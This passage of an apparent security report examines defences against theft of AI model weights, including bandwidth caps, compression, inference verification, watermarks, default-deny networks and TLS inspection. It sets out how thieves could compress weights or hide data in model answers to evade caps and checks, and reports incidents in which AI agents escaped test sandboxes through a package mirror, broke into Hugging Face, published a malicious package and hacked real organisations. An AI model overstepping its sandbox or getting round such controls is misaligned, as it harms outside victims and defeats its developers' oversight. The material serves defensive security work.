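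A cap also makes it hard to spread one training run over several sites, because the sites have to exchange the adjustments that each has computed for the weights. Ordinary training methods do this at every step. For the same model at two bytes per weight, a single uncompressed exchange is 5.6 TB, which would take almost four days under the example cap. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They speculate about a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites swap drives once a day. They leave open whether several layers of encryption could make long-distance links safe enough to avoid the problem.

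Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, produce large files. If a model has 90 layers and each passes on 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording all of them takes 1.4 MB per token. A million tokens, only a few books' worth of text, would use up nearly the whole daily allowance. These researchers therefore have to run their analysis next to the model and take out only the results. Redwood Research's proposal would put their servers in an intermediate zone beside the data centre and also limit what leaves that zone.

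Logs need similar treatment. Sending every server's detailed logs to an outside monitoring service uses up bandwidth and creates traffic in which a thief can hide stolen data. The company can store the full logs inside and send out only summaries and alerts. Crash files are riskier because they can include a copy of a server's memory, which may contain part of the weights.

Teams with deadlines ask for exceptions, such as a higher limit for one night or an uncapped route to one storage account. If nobody removes the exception afterwards, more data can leave than the company's calculations assume. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the next steps for its security controls in general.

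*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that exempted traffic from data-labelling contractors from the filters against biological misuse for almost a year. The same setting switched off the logging that would have recorded what the filters missed. Exceptions to a data cap should therefore expire automatically and stay in the logs. It also makes sense to require a second person's approval, as Anthropic already does for access to weights.

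### What gets past a cap

A cap protects small models much less than large ones. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB, which an attacker could send out in 46 minutes using the headroom in the example. A cap gives even less protection to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model to a particular task and typically take up 10 to 200 MB. If the underlying model is public, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing, and sending out 200 MB would take 35 seconds.

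A lower cap helps only a little. Suppose a small team runs such a model on its own premises and sends out 0.7 GB a day. A thief who could send out the same amount each day would need about 20 minutes to steal a 10 MB adapter and about seven hours to steal a 200 MB one.

Code and documents are too small for any workable cap to protect, and most copies are on laptops, which a cap on the data centre doesn't cover. The cap may also miss some weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is likely to become rarer.

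Someone who carries a drive out of the building also avoids the cap. Greenblatt proposes that nothing except people leave the data centre, that guards search everyone at a single door, and that maintenance staff work in groups that watch one another. This is hard to combine with the SL5 standard, under which drives full of weights leave the building as part of normal work. Encrypting the drives helps as long as the key travels separately, since a stolen drive is then useless by itself. The company also has to keep count of the drives, because a guard can't tell from the outside whether a drive holds one authorised checkpoint or an extra copy.

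An intruder may not need to take the weights. Greenblatt notes that someone who controls the servers could run the model there, without the company's monitoring, and send out only the answers. This is less harmful than theft because the company can end it by regaining control of its servers. Until then, the answers sent to the intruder are as small as those sent to ordinary users and fit easily under the cap.

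## How compression and traffic checks change what a cap achieves

The thief in the 2 TB example needs four days because neither side compresses anything. In practice, a thief can compress the weights before sending them, and the company can compress its customers' answers and then lower the cap. The company can also check that outgoing answers are what its model would have written, which leaves little room to hide stolen data in them.

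### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers routinely store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to reduce running costs. They rarely go much lower because the compressed model has to work straight away. A thief can compress the weights further, since they can repair the damaged copy with extra training elsewhere. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* measures how much further weights can be compressed when the thief can do this.

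The researchers shrank Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. They then trained the compressed model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model that started from random weights and got the same training scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give, so the extra training can't explain the result. At 0.58 bits per weight, or 28-fold compression, the score dropped to 48.4 percent.

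A model with 7 billion weights did worse after compression. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 percent at 3 bits per weight and to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits, which is only about 11-fold compression. But this model got a twentieth as much repair training, so the result doesn't show that larger models are harder to shrink.

They suspect the opposite. They report that compressing Llama-3-70B 160-fold hardly changes its weights, as measured by the average error between the original and compressed weights. They didn't run full tests of the compressed Llama models, so their work doesn't show whether the models would still be usable.

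There are reasons to doubt that 160-fold compression can give a near-perfect copy. Large networks tend to have smaller weights, so even a poor copy can have a small average error. The compression also leaves only 0.1 bits per weight. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, then by information theory 0.1 bits each could remove at most 13 percent of the error left by replacing every weight with the average. A near-perfect copy would need strong patterns in the weights that the compression could exploit.

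Compression also saves a thief less time if the company already stores its model with fewer bits per weight. Uncompressed, the 2 TB model takes four days to send through the spare 0.5 TB a day. If it uses 16 bits per weight, 16-fold compression to one bit per weight leaves 125 GB, which takes six hours. If it uses 4 bits, as Kimi K3 does, compression to one bit leaves 500 GB, which takes a day.

Making the weights harder to compress has helped very little so far. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens with an added penalty for patterns that compression can use, which made it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. In the example, six hours would become at most 6.6. They also tried changing the stored weights at intervals, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. This takes few resources, but they found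 that an attacker could undo it.

### Time and the chance of detection

The same paper models a thief who can't use any spare capacity and has to hide the weights in answers sent to accounts under the thief's control:

days needed = M ÷ (r × E × N × s)

chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)^days

M is the size of the model in bits, and r is the factor by which the thief shrinks it. Each of N accounts receives E bits per day, and a share s of those bits can carry hidden data. The chance of detection on any given day is p.

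The paper's version of the first formula multiplies M by a compression ratio c, which it defines as the reduction in size. The formula works only if c is the fraction of the original size that remains, and the paper's table of inputs uses 1/32. Anyone who follows the definition and enters 32 gets an answer 1,024 times too long.

The calculation assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. It also assumes that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, hides data in a tenth of what they receive and has a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. The result depends heavily on what the service sends its users.

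| What each user receives per day | Whole model | Shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For the text service, compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from about 1 in 400 to 83 percent. However, this requires a 32-fold reduction, and a 28-fold reduction already lowered the small model's score by 8 points.

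The weakest input is the chance of detection, which stays at 0.1 percent a day however much data the thief moves. The researchers acknowledge that heavier activity should be easier to spot. A better security team with an even chance of catching the intruder each day would stop the four-day theft in the 2 TB example 94 percent of the time, but the six-hour one only 16 percent of the time.

The table also shows that speech and video need far more bandwidth than text, so the researchers propose generating them on separate machines and physically limiting the link from the servers that hold the language model. Those servers would then send out only text, even if the customer receives a video.

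### How far a company can shrink its answers

A company has an advantage because ordinary text is easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* compares several compression methods. The ratios below are the compressed size divided by the size of the text at about 15 bits per token. That is close to the two bytes per token used to calculate the example's 1 TB of daily output.

| Method | Share of original size | What the customer gets |
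|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compressors, such as gzip | 0.36 to 0.49 | The exact answer |
| A general language model | 0.18 | The exact answer |
| A language model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | The exact answer |
| A shorter rewrite, then compressed | 0.03 to 0.04 | A shorter answer |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | A smaller model's answer |

The first three rows use real chatbot conversations, and the last two mostly use mathematics, science and programming problems. The paper's main results list a much worse ratio of 0.77 for gzip, but an appendix lists 0.44 for the same conversations.

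To compress text with a language model, the sender and receiver run the same model. At each step, the model predicts the next token, and the sender uses a short code for a likely token and a long code for an unlikely one. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The receiver makes the same predictions, so it can turn the codes back into text. The receiving machine is outside the cap, so it has to use a model whose theft the company could accept. The researchers used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

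They then sorted the conversations into topics, such as programming and role-play, and trained a small adapter for each of ten topics. Software that chose an adapter from both the question and the answer picked the right one 72 percent of the time, and the average token took 1.37 bits. When the software used only the customer's question, it was right 55 percent of the time, but the compression ratio was still 0.10 because even a wrong adapter compressed the text better than the unadapted model did. Encyclopedia text compressed less well, with a ratio of 0.15 using adapters.

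Compression takes computing time at both ends. One terabyte of answers a day is about 500 billion tokens, and a model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 14 billion operations on each. Compressing a day's answers would take about 200 chips running all day, if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Decompression is slower because the receiver must recover each token before predicting the next, and it could easily take three to five times as many chips. A customer who reads the answer as it arrives might notice only a short delay, since a modern AI chip can run a model of this size in a few thousandths of a second per token.

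Reliability is harder, because if the two machines compute even slightly different probabilities, the receiver can decode a wrong token, which then spoils the predictions for every later token. Such differences are normal between chips, software versions and batch sizes. The company can match the machines exactly or add extra bits to limit the damage. In one test on transcripts, a method that added extra bits used 0.75 bits per token, where a perfect code would have needed 0.45.

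A rewrite saves more but changes what the customer receives. The model writes a full answer and then condenses it to about a quarter of its length, so the customer has to wait for both steps. The researchers checked that a model could still reach the correct result from the short version, but they didn't test whether people found it as clear as the full answer.

### Sending ten bits instead of an answer

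The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its draft, so only ten bits leave the data centre. The questions don't need to cross the link, because the data centre can run its own copy of the small model to generate them. If the copies don't match exactly, the outside copy can send its questions in over a data diode.

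The researchers tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the large one. The recovery rate is the share of problems that Haiku first got wrong and then got right, out of those that Opus could solve. For comparison, they also let Haiku answer its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Opus answers | Haiku answers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 110 | 23% | 19% |
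| Algebra | 85 | 28% | 29% |
| Geometry | 51 | 37% | 28% |
| Number theory | 12 | 72% | 67% |
| Short Python programs | 44 | 38% | 36% |
| Competition mathematics | 34 | 7% | 11% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | 206 | 8% | 7% |

The highest rate comes from only 12 problems. In most rows Haiku did nearly as well by questioning itself, so much of the improvement came from rechecking its own work rather than from anything Opus knew. The conditions may also have been too favourable, because according to the main text Opus could see the correct answer when it replied, and a company would not have the answers to its customers' questions. According to an appendix, however, Opus relied on its own solution.

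This method can't replace ordinary answers yet. A company would need to recognise when ten bits are enough and send the other answers in full, but the researchers' attempts to have a model judge this didn't improve the results. The answers sent in full would also use most of the bandwidth. If half the answers needed only ten bits and the rest had a compression ratio of 0.09, the average would be about 0.045, which is only twice as good as compressing everything. Customers would also have to wait for a draft, the replies and a revision.

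### The 2 TB example with compression on both sides

Suppose the company compresses its text tenfold, which is roughly what the topic adapters achieved. The 1 TB of daily output becomes 0.1 TB, and the company can lower the cap from 1.5 TB to 0.15 TB. The headroom falls from 0.5 TB to 0.05 TB.

| Who compresses | File to steal | Headroom per day | Time using the headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 4 days |
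| The thief | 125 GB | 0.5 TB | 6 hours |
| Both | 125 GB | 0.05 TB | 2.5 days |
| The company | 2 TB | 0.05 TB | 40 days |

The company gets back most of the time it had lost, but only if it lowers the cap. If it compresses its answers but leaves the cap at 1.5 TB, the headroom grows to 1.4 TB and the thief needs about two hours.

Traffic that is already compressed also limits the gain. If a tenth of the output is compressed images, the total falls only to 0.19 TB. The company also needs spare capacity for days when customers ask about topics that compress less well.

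Well-compressed text and compressed or encrypted weights all look like random data, so a filter on the capped link can't tell the text from the weights by appearance. Any content check has to happen before compression or after decompression.

### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A thief can hide data in ordinary-looking answers by choosing between words that would both fit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes inference verification to limit this.

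A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software draws one at random using a starting number called a seed. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the draws and should get almost the same text. In the proposed system, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of the logged prompts and looks for tokens the model would have been very unlikely to produce with that seed.

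The match isn't perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could reasonably have come out differently. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice of those tokens. Where the server would accept either of two tokens, for example, the thief can send one bit by choosing between them.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts. With the largest model, each token could hide about 0.08 bits of data, less than 0.5 percent of the 16 bits it could otherwise carry. A thief who hides data this way would therefore need more than 200 times as long as one who uses all 16 bits.

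This mathematical limit on what the server would accept doesn't require guessing the thief's method, but it does depend on the prompts and the machines. A thief may find prompts that allow more choices, a possibility the researchers leave to future work. Commercial services may also vary more than a test machine. When the researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points in the text, compared with 0.2 percent for a Llama model on their own equipment.

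The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. The graphs use percentages, so the researchers almost certainly meant 0.01 percent.

Even the lower false-alarm rate is high for a busy service because it applies to each token. A 1,000-word answer has about 1,300 tokens, so around 12 percent of legitimate answers of that length would contain at least one false alarm. A security team can't investigate each alarm, so it has to add up the scores by customer, by machine or over time. The researchers leave that choice to each company because it depends on how a thief spreads the data.

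### What the check has to trust

The system is designed to tolerate a thief who fully controls the servers that run the model, but the thief must not control certain other parts. A thief who could alter the logs could record a genuine answer and send a different one. If they could predict which answers the company will check, they could hide data in the others, and if they could influence the seeds, they could encode data in the random draws. The paper's threat model lets customers choose seeds, but an appendix rules this out, and a company that relies on the limit should too.

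The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives a thief another target. But it only has to report whether answers passed, so the company can cap the server's outgoing data at a tiny fraction of what the main servers need.

Checking an answer is three to ten times faster than writing it, according to the researchers, because the server can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. Checking a random 1 percent of answers should add about 1 percent or less to the computing bill. It adds no delay if the company does it afterwards from the logs. Holding each answer until it passes means checking every answer, and customers can no longer watch the text appear as the model writes it.

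A small sample is enough to detect a persistent thief. If 1 percent of messages carried stolen data, checking 460 at random would give a 99 percent chance of including at least one. But the unchecked messages would already have been sent. A thief willing to be caught could ignore the 0.5 percent limit and send as much as possible before the company reacted, and only the cap would slow the theft.

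### How verification combines with a cap

In the 2 TB example, 0.5 percent of 1 TB is 5 GB a day. At that rate, stealing the whole model would take 400 days, and stealing the 125 GB version would take 25. Compressing the model therefore weakens verification as much as it weakens a cap.

The company's compression doesn't strengthen verification in the same way. The thief hides data in the choice of words, which compression doesn't change, so the thief can still send out up to 5 GB a day. That is 5 percent of the compressed output, so verification slows the thief 20-fold, rather than 200-fold, compared with filling that output entirely with stolen data. Multiplying the gains from compression and verification would therefore count part of the benefit twice.

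Verification also doesn't stop a thief from sending raw data through unused headroom. With 0.05 TB a day to spare, the thief still finishes in 2.5 days. To prevent this, the gateway has to drop anything that doesn't belong to a logged request. Logs, backups and engineers' remote sessions aren't model output, so they need a separate link with its own cap. If 20 GB of this traffic went out unchecked each day, it could carry four times as much stolen material as all the checked answers combined.

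Small files can still get out at 5 GB a day. The 1 GB code repository would take less than five hours and the 50 KB research note less than a second. The check also doesn't stop a customer from training an imitation of the model on its answers, since those answers are genuine.

The researchers present verification as one layer among several. It may be easier to justify because the alarm that detects theft also goes off when a software fault makes a server produce the wrong text. They thank Jacob Lagerros in the acknowledgements for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, which suggests that it has already been used outside the laboratory.

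### Marks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it can help establish where stolen weights came from. It is a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights, different for each copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests a 128-bit watermark, which is enough to record when and on which server the company loaded the copy. Investigators who find the stolen model can use this record to narrow down the logs they need to search, and the company can use it as evidence in court.

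Computing the mark for one layer took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020. The company can add the mark when it loads the model. The mark doesn't slow down answers, because the model performs the same calculations as before. The researchers consider it the most attractive of the defences they tested.

The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens with its message intact, but the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief who compresses the model may also damage the mark by accident, because compression replaces the exact weights with approximations and repairing the model takes further training. In the 1.5-billion-weight experiment, that repair took 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as much training as the mark is known to survive.

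To read the mark, the company also has to get hold of the stolen weights. It could do that if the thief publishes them or the police seize a server, but not if a foreign intelligence service runs the model in its own building.

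## Filtering and inspecting network traffic

A cap limits how much data can leave, but any workable cap would let a 50 KB research note through to any destination. Destination rules offer some protection even for a file that small because they limit where data may go, whatever its size.

A blocklist blocks connections to listed destinations and allows all others. A category filter blocks whole types of website, such as file sharing or webmail, and allows the rest, using a classification that a vendor maintains. Under a default-deny policy, the network drops every connection unless its destination is on an allowlist.

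The choice between a blocklist, a category filter and default-deny matters most for new sites. A thief can register a new domain name for a few dollars, and no blocklist will include it. A category filter will treat it as uncategorised, and a company that blocks uncategorised sites also blocks many harmless small ones. Default-deny stops the connection because the site isn't on the company's allowlist.

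Default-deny suits servers because they do much the same work every day. A training cluster may need to connect only to a package repository, a time server, a monitoring service and the company's own storage. An attempt to connect to anything else is unusual enough to justify an alert, so the rule also helps detect intruders.

Default-deny suits laptops badly because a researcher may read papers, forums and documentation on hundreds of sites, with new ones every day. Blocklists and category filters interrupt this work less but miss more leaks. One compromise is to let laptops read most sites but upload only to approved ones. The company then has to inspect the contents of encrypted requests to tell uploads from downloads, and even a request to read a page can carry some data in the page's address. Another compromise is to keep sensitive code in remote workspaces, where default-deny is practical,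 and place relatively few restrictions on the laptop's own browser.

### One outgoing connection

When a job on a training server needs a package from a public software registry, the server looks up the registry's name on the company's name server to get its numeric address. Under default-deny, the name server returns addresses only for names on the allowed list and logs requests for any others.

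DNS lookups need this restriction because they can carry data themselves. Name servers forward lookups for a domain to whoever runs it, so the name being looked up can contain a short message. At 150 bytes per lookup, a 50 KB note would take about 330 lookups and a 2 TB model about 13 billion.

Once the server has the address, it tries to connect, and a firewall checks the address and type of connection against its rules. An address doesn't reliably identify a website, because thousands of unrelated sites can share one. A safer firewall rule therefore lets servers connect only to the company's proxy, a machine that makes outside connections on their behalf.

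The server sends the proxy the name of the registry. The proxy checks whether the server may use that registry and, if so, opens the connection and logs the time, the server, the registry and the number of bytes sent in each direction. If the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, the log won't show which file went out. A 2 TB upload would still stand out in the byte count, but a file as small as a research note wouldn't.

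### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its security (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). According to Dataconomy's summary of the report (2025), a "deny-by-default" policy required explicit authorisation for every external connection. The Decoder said the policy was meant to prevent leaks of model weights.

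In 2026, after AI agents escaped from a test environment, OpenAI published a technical report describing the isolated containers in which agents ran code. Some containers had no internet access, while others could reach the web through a centrally controlled cache. After the incident, OpenAI began restricting its research clusters to "a tightly controlled set of approved destinations". The clusters had evidently been able to reach other destinations before then, whatever the company's general policy required. Explicit approval is a weak control if an approved service can reach the whole internet.

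Anthropic made a similar change as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This implies that at least some of them didn't when the effort began, almost a year after the company announced its bandwidth caps.

### When an allowed destination is also an exit

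OpenAI's containers got their software packages from a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and passes them on. The mirror had internet access only for that purpose, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May 2026, agents found a flaw that let them use the mirror to send requests to any site. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in early July after an outage, but within days agents found another way to reach the internet through it.

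One of those agents first tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through the mirror. Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, looking for answers to the cybersecurity problems OpenAI had set them. The block on direct connections worked, but the containers could still reach a machine with far more access than they had.

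The web cache was another way out. In May, agents in an unrelated experiment used it to write to Hugging Face with login tokens that other people had exposed online. They set up a small relay program there that forwarded a request to Google. Access to a site that lets visitors run programs can therefore give access to many other destinations.

A company can close the package route by narrowing the rule in stages.

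| Rule | What a thief on the server could still do |
|---|---|
| Servers may connect to the public registry | Publish a package that contains stolen files |
| Servers may only download from the registry | Send short messages in the names of requested packages |
| Servers use a mirror that may connect anywhere | Send files anywhere, if the mirror has a suitable flaw |
| Servers use a mirror that may only download from the registry | Send short messages, as with direct downloads |
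| Servers use an internal store with no outside connection, which a separate machine fills with approved packages | Nothing by this route without also taking over the separate machine |

The risk in the first row is real, because many registries let anyone with an account publish packages. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the main Python package registry, and published a malicious package. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

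The last row is the rule to aim for on servers that hold weights. It is less convenient, because packages that nobody has approved are unavailable. The mirror in the fourth row is more convenient, but a separate firewall has to enforce its list of destinations, just as something other than the servers has to enforce a cap.

Public code hosts are harder to restrict because engineers upload to them as part of their work. The company's repositories and everyone else's often share a domain name, so a rule based on domain names can't separate them. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can allow downloads from any public repository but uploads only to the company's own, because git, the usual tool for copying repositories, uses different requests for downloads and uploads. Git can also connect over SSH, an encrypted protocol that a web proxy doesn't read, so the firewall has to block SSH connections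 to that host.

A company that keeps all its repositories on an internal server can ban uploads to public hosts and grant a few exceptions for open-source projects. A company with narrow rules also needs separate controls for personal accounts on the services it allows.

### Boundaries that fail silently

Engineers complain within minutes when a firewall blocks too much, but they get no error message when it blocks too little, so the mistake is easy to miss.

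Anthropic found this out in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Its models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment run by an outside partner. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In three incidents, the earliest from April, models broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed, and nor had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its findings.

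In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the review's first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In a similar case, a model Meta was developing reached the internet and hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

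None of these cases was a theft of weights or source code, and Anthropic's tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The cases are still good evidence about boundaries, because an open route would have gone just as unnoticed if a thief had been using it. Individual runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough to send out a lot of data.

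OpenAI detected some of its agents' activity before the July outage. An internal team saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, and in late June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff on call traced the scanning to a test and advised that it could continue. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the agents' activity was. IANS Research criticised the company in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) for not adding enough monitoring after it learned that agents had internet access.

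A company can detect silent failures by testing the boundary from inside. A machine in the closed network can regularly try to reach an outside server that the company owns but hasn't put on the allowed list, and raise an alarm if the connection succeeds. The test should cover direct connections, DNS lookups, the proxy and every shared service, over both IPv4 and IPv6, since administrators sometimes write rules for only one. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI is adding automated probes.

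### Reading encrypted traffic

Destination rules can't stop an engineer from sending a secret document to a site that the company allows. To stop that, the company has to read the upload, but almost all web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. TLS inspection decrypts this traffic at the company's proxy, examines it and encrypts it again.

A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the browser trusts. The IT department adds the company's own authority to the trusted list on every laptop, so the laptops accept certificates that the company's proxy issues for any site.

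When an engineer opens a website, the proxy intercepts the connection and starts its own encrypted session with the site. It checks the site's certificate, then creates a substitute in the site's name and sends it to the browser. The browser accepts the substitute and starts an encrypted session with the proxy. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues explain in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017) that users are unlikely to notice the interception unless they check the certificate by hand.

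Between the two sessions, the proxy has the traffic in readable form, so it can inspect the full URL, whether the request is an upload and what the file contains. DLP software compares the content with the company's rules, and the proxy then either blocks the request or re-encrypts it and sends it on.

### What inspection cannot read

Some applications accept only particular certificates that their developers have built in. This is called pinning, and it makes the application refuse the proxy's substitute. Durumeric and colleagues point out that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the check when an administrator had installed the certificate authority, so pinning did not stop inspection in those browsers. The problem is therefore mostly with other software, such as phone apps and file-sync programs. The company has to block an application that uses pinning or let its traffic through unread.

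Inspection removes only the encryption that TLS adds. If someone encrypts a file before uploading it, the proxy can detect the destination and size but can't read the contents. It can't read end-to-end encrypted messages for the same reason. A company can block encrypted archives bound for unapproved sites, although some encrypted data is hard to tell from compressed data.

Some inspection products can't decrypt QUIC, a newer protocol that browsers increasingly use for web traffic. Organizations usually block QUIC at the firewall, which makes browsers fall back to the older method.

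A proxy can still inspect traffic that uses TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. But TLS 1.3 removed the options that sometimes let a company record traffic to a server and decrypt it later with the server's private key. According to *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020), the banking industry then promoted a rival protocol that was easier to monitor, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed it. The change mainly affects companies monitoring their own servers, which the US standards agency NIST covers in its guidance *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*. Companies never had the private keys of outside websites, so they always needed a proxy to read traffic to them.

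A firewall that doesn't decrypt traffic can still allow or block a site by its name, which the browser normally sends in readable form at the start of a connection. With a newer feature called Encrypted Client Hello, the browser encrypts the real name and shows only a general one, typically that of the company hosting the site. The firewall then has to allow or block all of that host's customers together.

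Companies can avoid this on devices they manage by turning the feature off in the browser, stopping their name server from returning the keys the feature needs, or setting browsers to use the proxy explicitly, which requires the browser to send the proxy the real name. They can't do this on a visitor's phone, which is one reason to keep such devices on a separate network.

### Measured side effects

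Inspecting traffic can weaken its encryption, because the proxy's connection to the site may be less secure than the browser's would have been. Durumeric and colleagues measured how often this happened in the mid-2010s. Each browser starts a TLS connection in a characteristic way, so a connection labeled as coming from Firefox that starts differently has probably passed through a proxy or antivirus program. They applied this test to nearly eight billion connections at three services.

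| Service | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Online shops | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% |

Among connections that passed through network devices rather than software on the user's computer, 62 percent became less secure and 58 percent had severe weaknesses. In direct tests of twelve corporate inspection devices, eleven exposed connections to known attacks with their default settings.

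The test misses proxies that copy the browser's settings exactly. Copying them is good practice, so the study may have missed some of the better products. If so, interception is more common than the table suggests, and less harmful on average.

*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) reports a larger set of tests, run on 13 products between July 2017 and March 2018. Four didn't check websites' certificates by default, and one of these still didn't after the researchers turned checking on. An attacker between such a proxy and a website could impersonate the site, and the user's browser would show no warning. Three products came with ready-made signing keys, so someone could extract the key from their own copy and use it against another customer. Eleven accepted certificates that relied on MD5, an obsolete algorithm that can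 let attackers forge certificates.

These products are now eight to ten years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the faults are today, but they do show what to test for. A security team can present a proxy with expired, forged and self-signed certificates before buying it and after each update.

The US government has warned about the same weakness. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the laptop can verify only its connection to the proxy, so it has to rely on the proxy to check the real site. The National Security Agency later issued an advisory that covers ways to reduce the risks of inspection but doesn't call for companies to abandon it. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encourages administrators to apply that guidance.

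The proxy handles an AI company's passwords and research notes in readable form, so an intruder who controls it can collect them from the whole company. An intruder who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to every laptop that trusts the key. The key should therefore be kept in hardware that doesn't release it, and few people should be able to administer the proxy or read what it stores.

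### What filtering costs engineers

Developer tools are often the first to break. Many keep their own list of trusted certificates and reject the ones the proxy substitutes, so engineers have to add the company's certificate to each tool and each container. Some will turn off certificate checking instead, which gets the tool working but lets an attacker impersonate the servers it connects to.

Under a default-deny policy, the security team has to review requests for new destinations and packages. If 500 engineers each need one a month, the team gets about 25 requests per working day, which take a little over four hours at ten minutes each. When approval is slow, people tend to ask for broad permissions, such as access to a whole cloud provider rather than one storage folder. Automatically approving packages already in use elsewhere in the company reduces the number of requests to review,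 and an expiry date on each entry keeps the allowlist from growing indefinitely.

Privacy limits what a company can inspect. Staff use work laptops to visit their bank's or doctor's website, and employment or privacy law may restrict monitoring. Companies commonly exempt such sites from decryption, but anyone can then send data out uninspected through an exempt site that accepts messages or files. Exempting a short list of named banks and clinics is safer than exempting a vendor's whole "finance" or "health" category.

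Remote staff aren't behind the office firewall, so their laptops need software that sends traffic through the company's proxy from any network and blocks it if the proxy is unavailable. This slows distant sites, and a proxy outage stops everyone's work. Hotel Wi-Fi also needs an exception, since guests usually have to sign in on a web page before they can reach the proxy.

Tightening rules in a hurry can be much more disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research environments, which included isolating more work from the internet. Staff reviewed paused workloads one by one. A month after the company disclosed the incident, a significant number of workloads involving its upcoming Astra model were still on hold.

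### The effect on weights and on small files

For weights, default-deny on the servers is a strong control. It blocks almost every destination, and the few that remain are poorly suited to receiving a large model. If an allowed registry accepts files of up to 100 MB, a 2 TB model needs 20,000 of them, and the registry or the company would probably notice. TLS inspection adds little, because a thief can encrypt the weights first and the byte count already reveals a large transfer. The main risks are a shared service that can reach more destinations than the servers can, and a rule that has stopped working without anyone noticing.

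Someone could upload the 1 GB code repository to the same registry as ten files, and the research note as one. Default-deny rules still protect copies that exist only on servers or in remote workspaces. An ordinary laptop can reach so many sites that destination rules block only the most obvious routes out.

TLS inspection helps more with source code, mainly against careless employees and hurried thieves who upload a file as it is. A planted insider can encrypt the file first or photograph the screen. Even when the file is unencrypted, decrypting the traffic only lets the DLP software scan it, and the software still has to recognise the company's code among everything else that engineers send.

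## Recognising source code and documents in outgoing data

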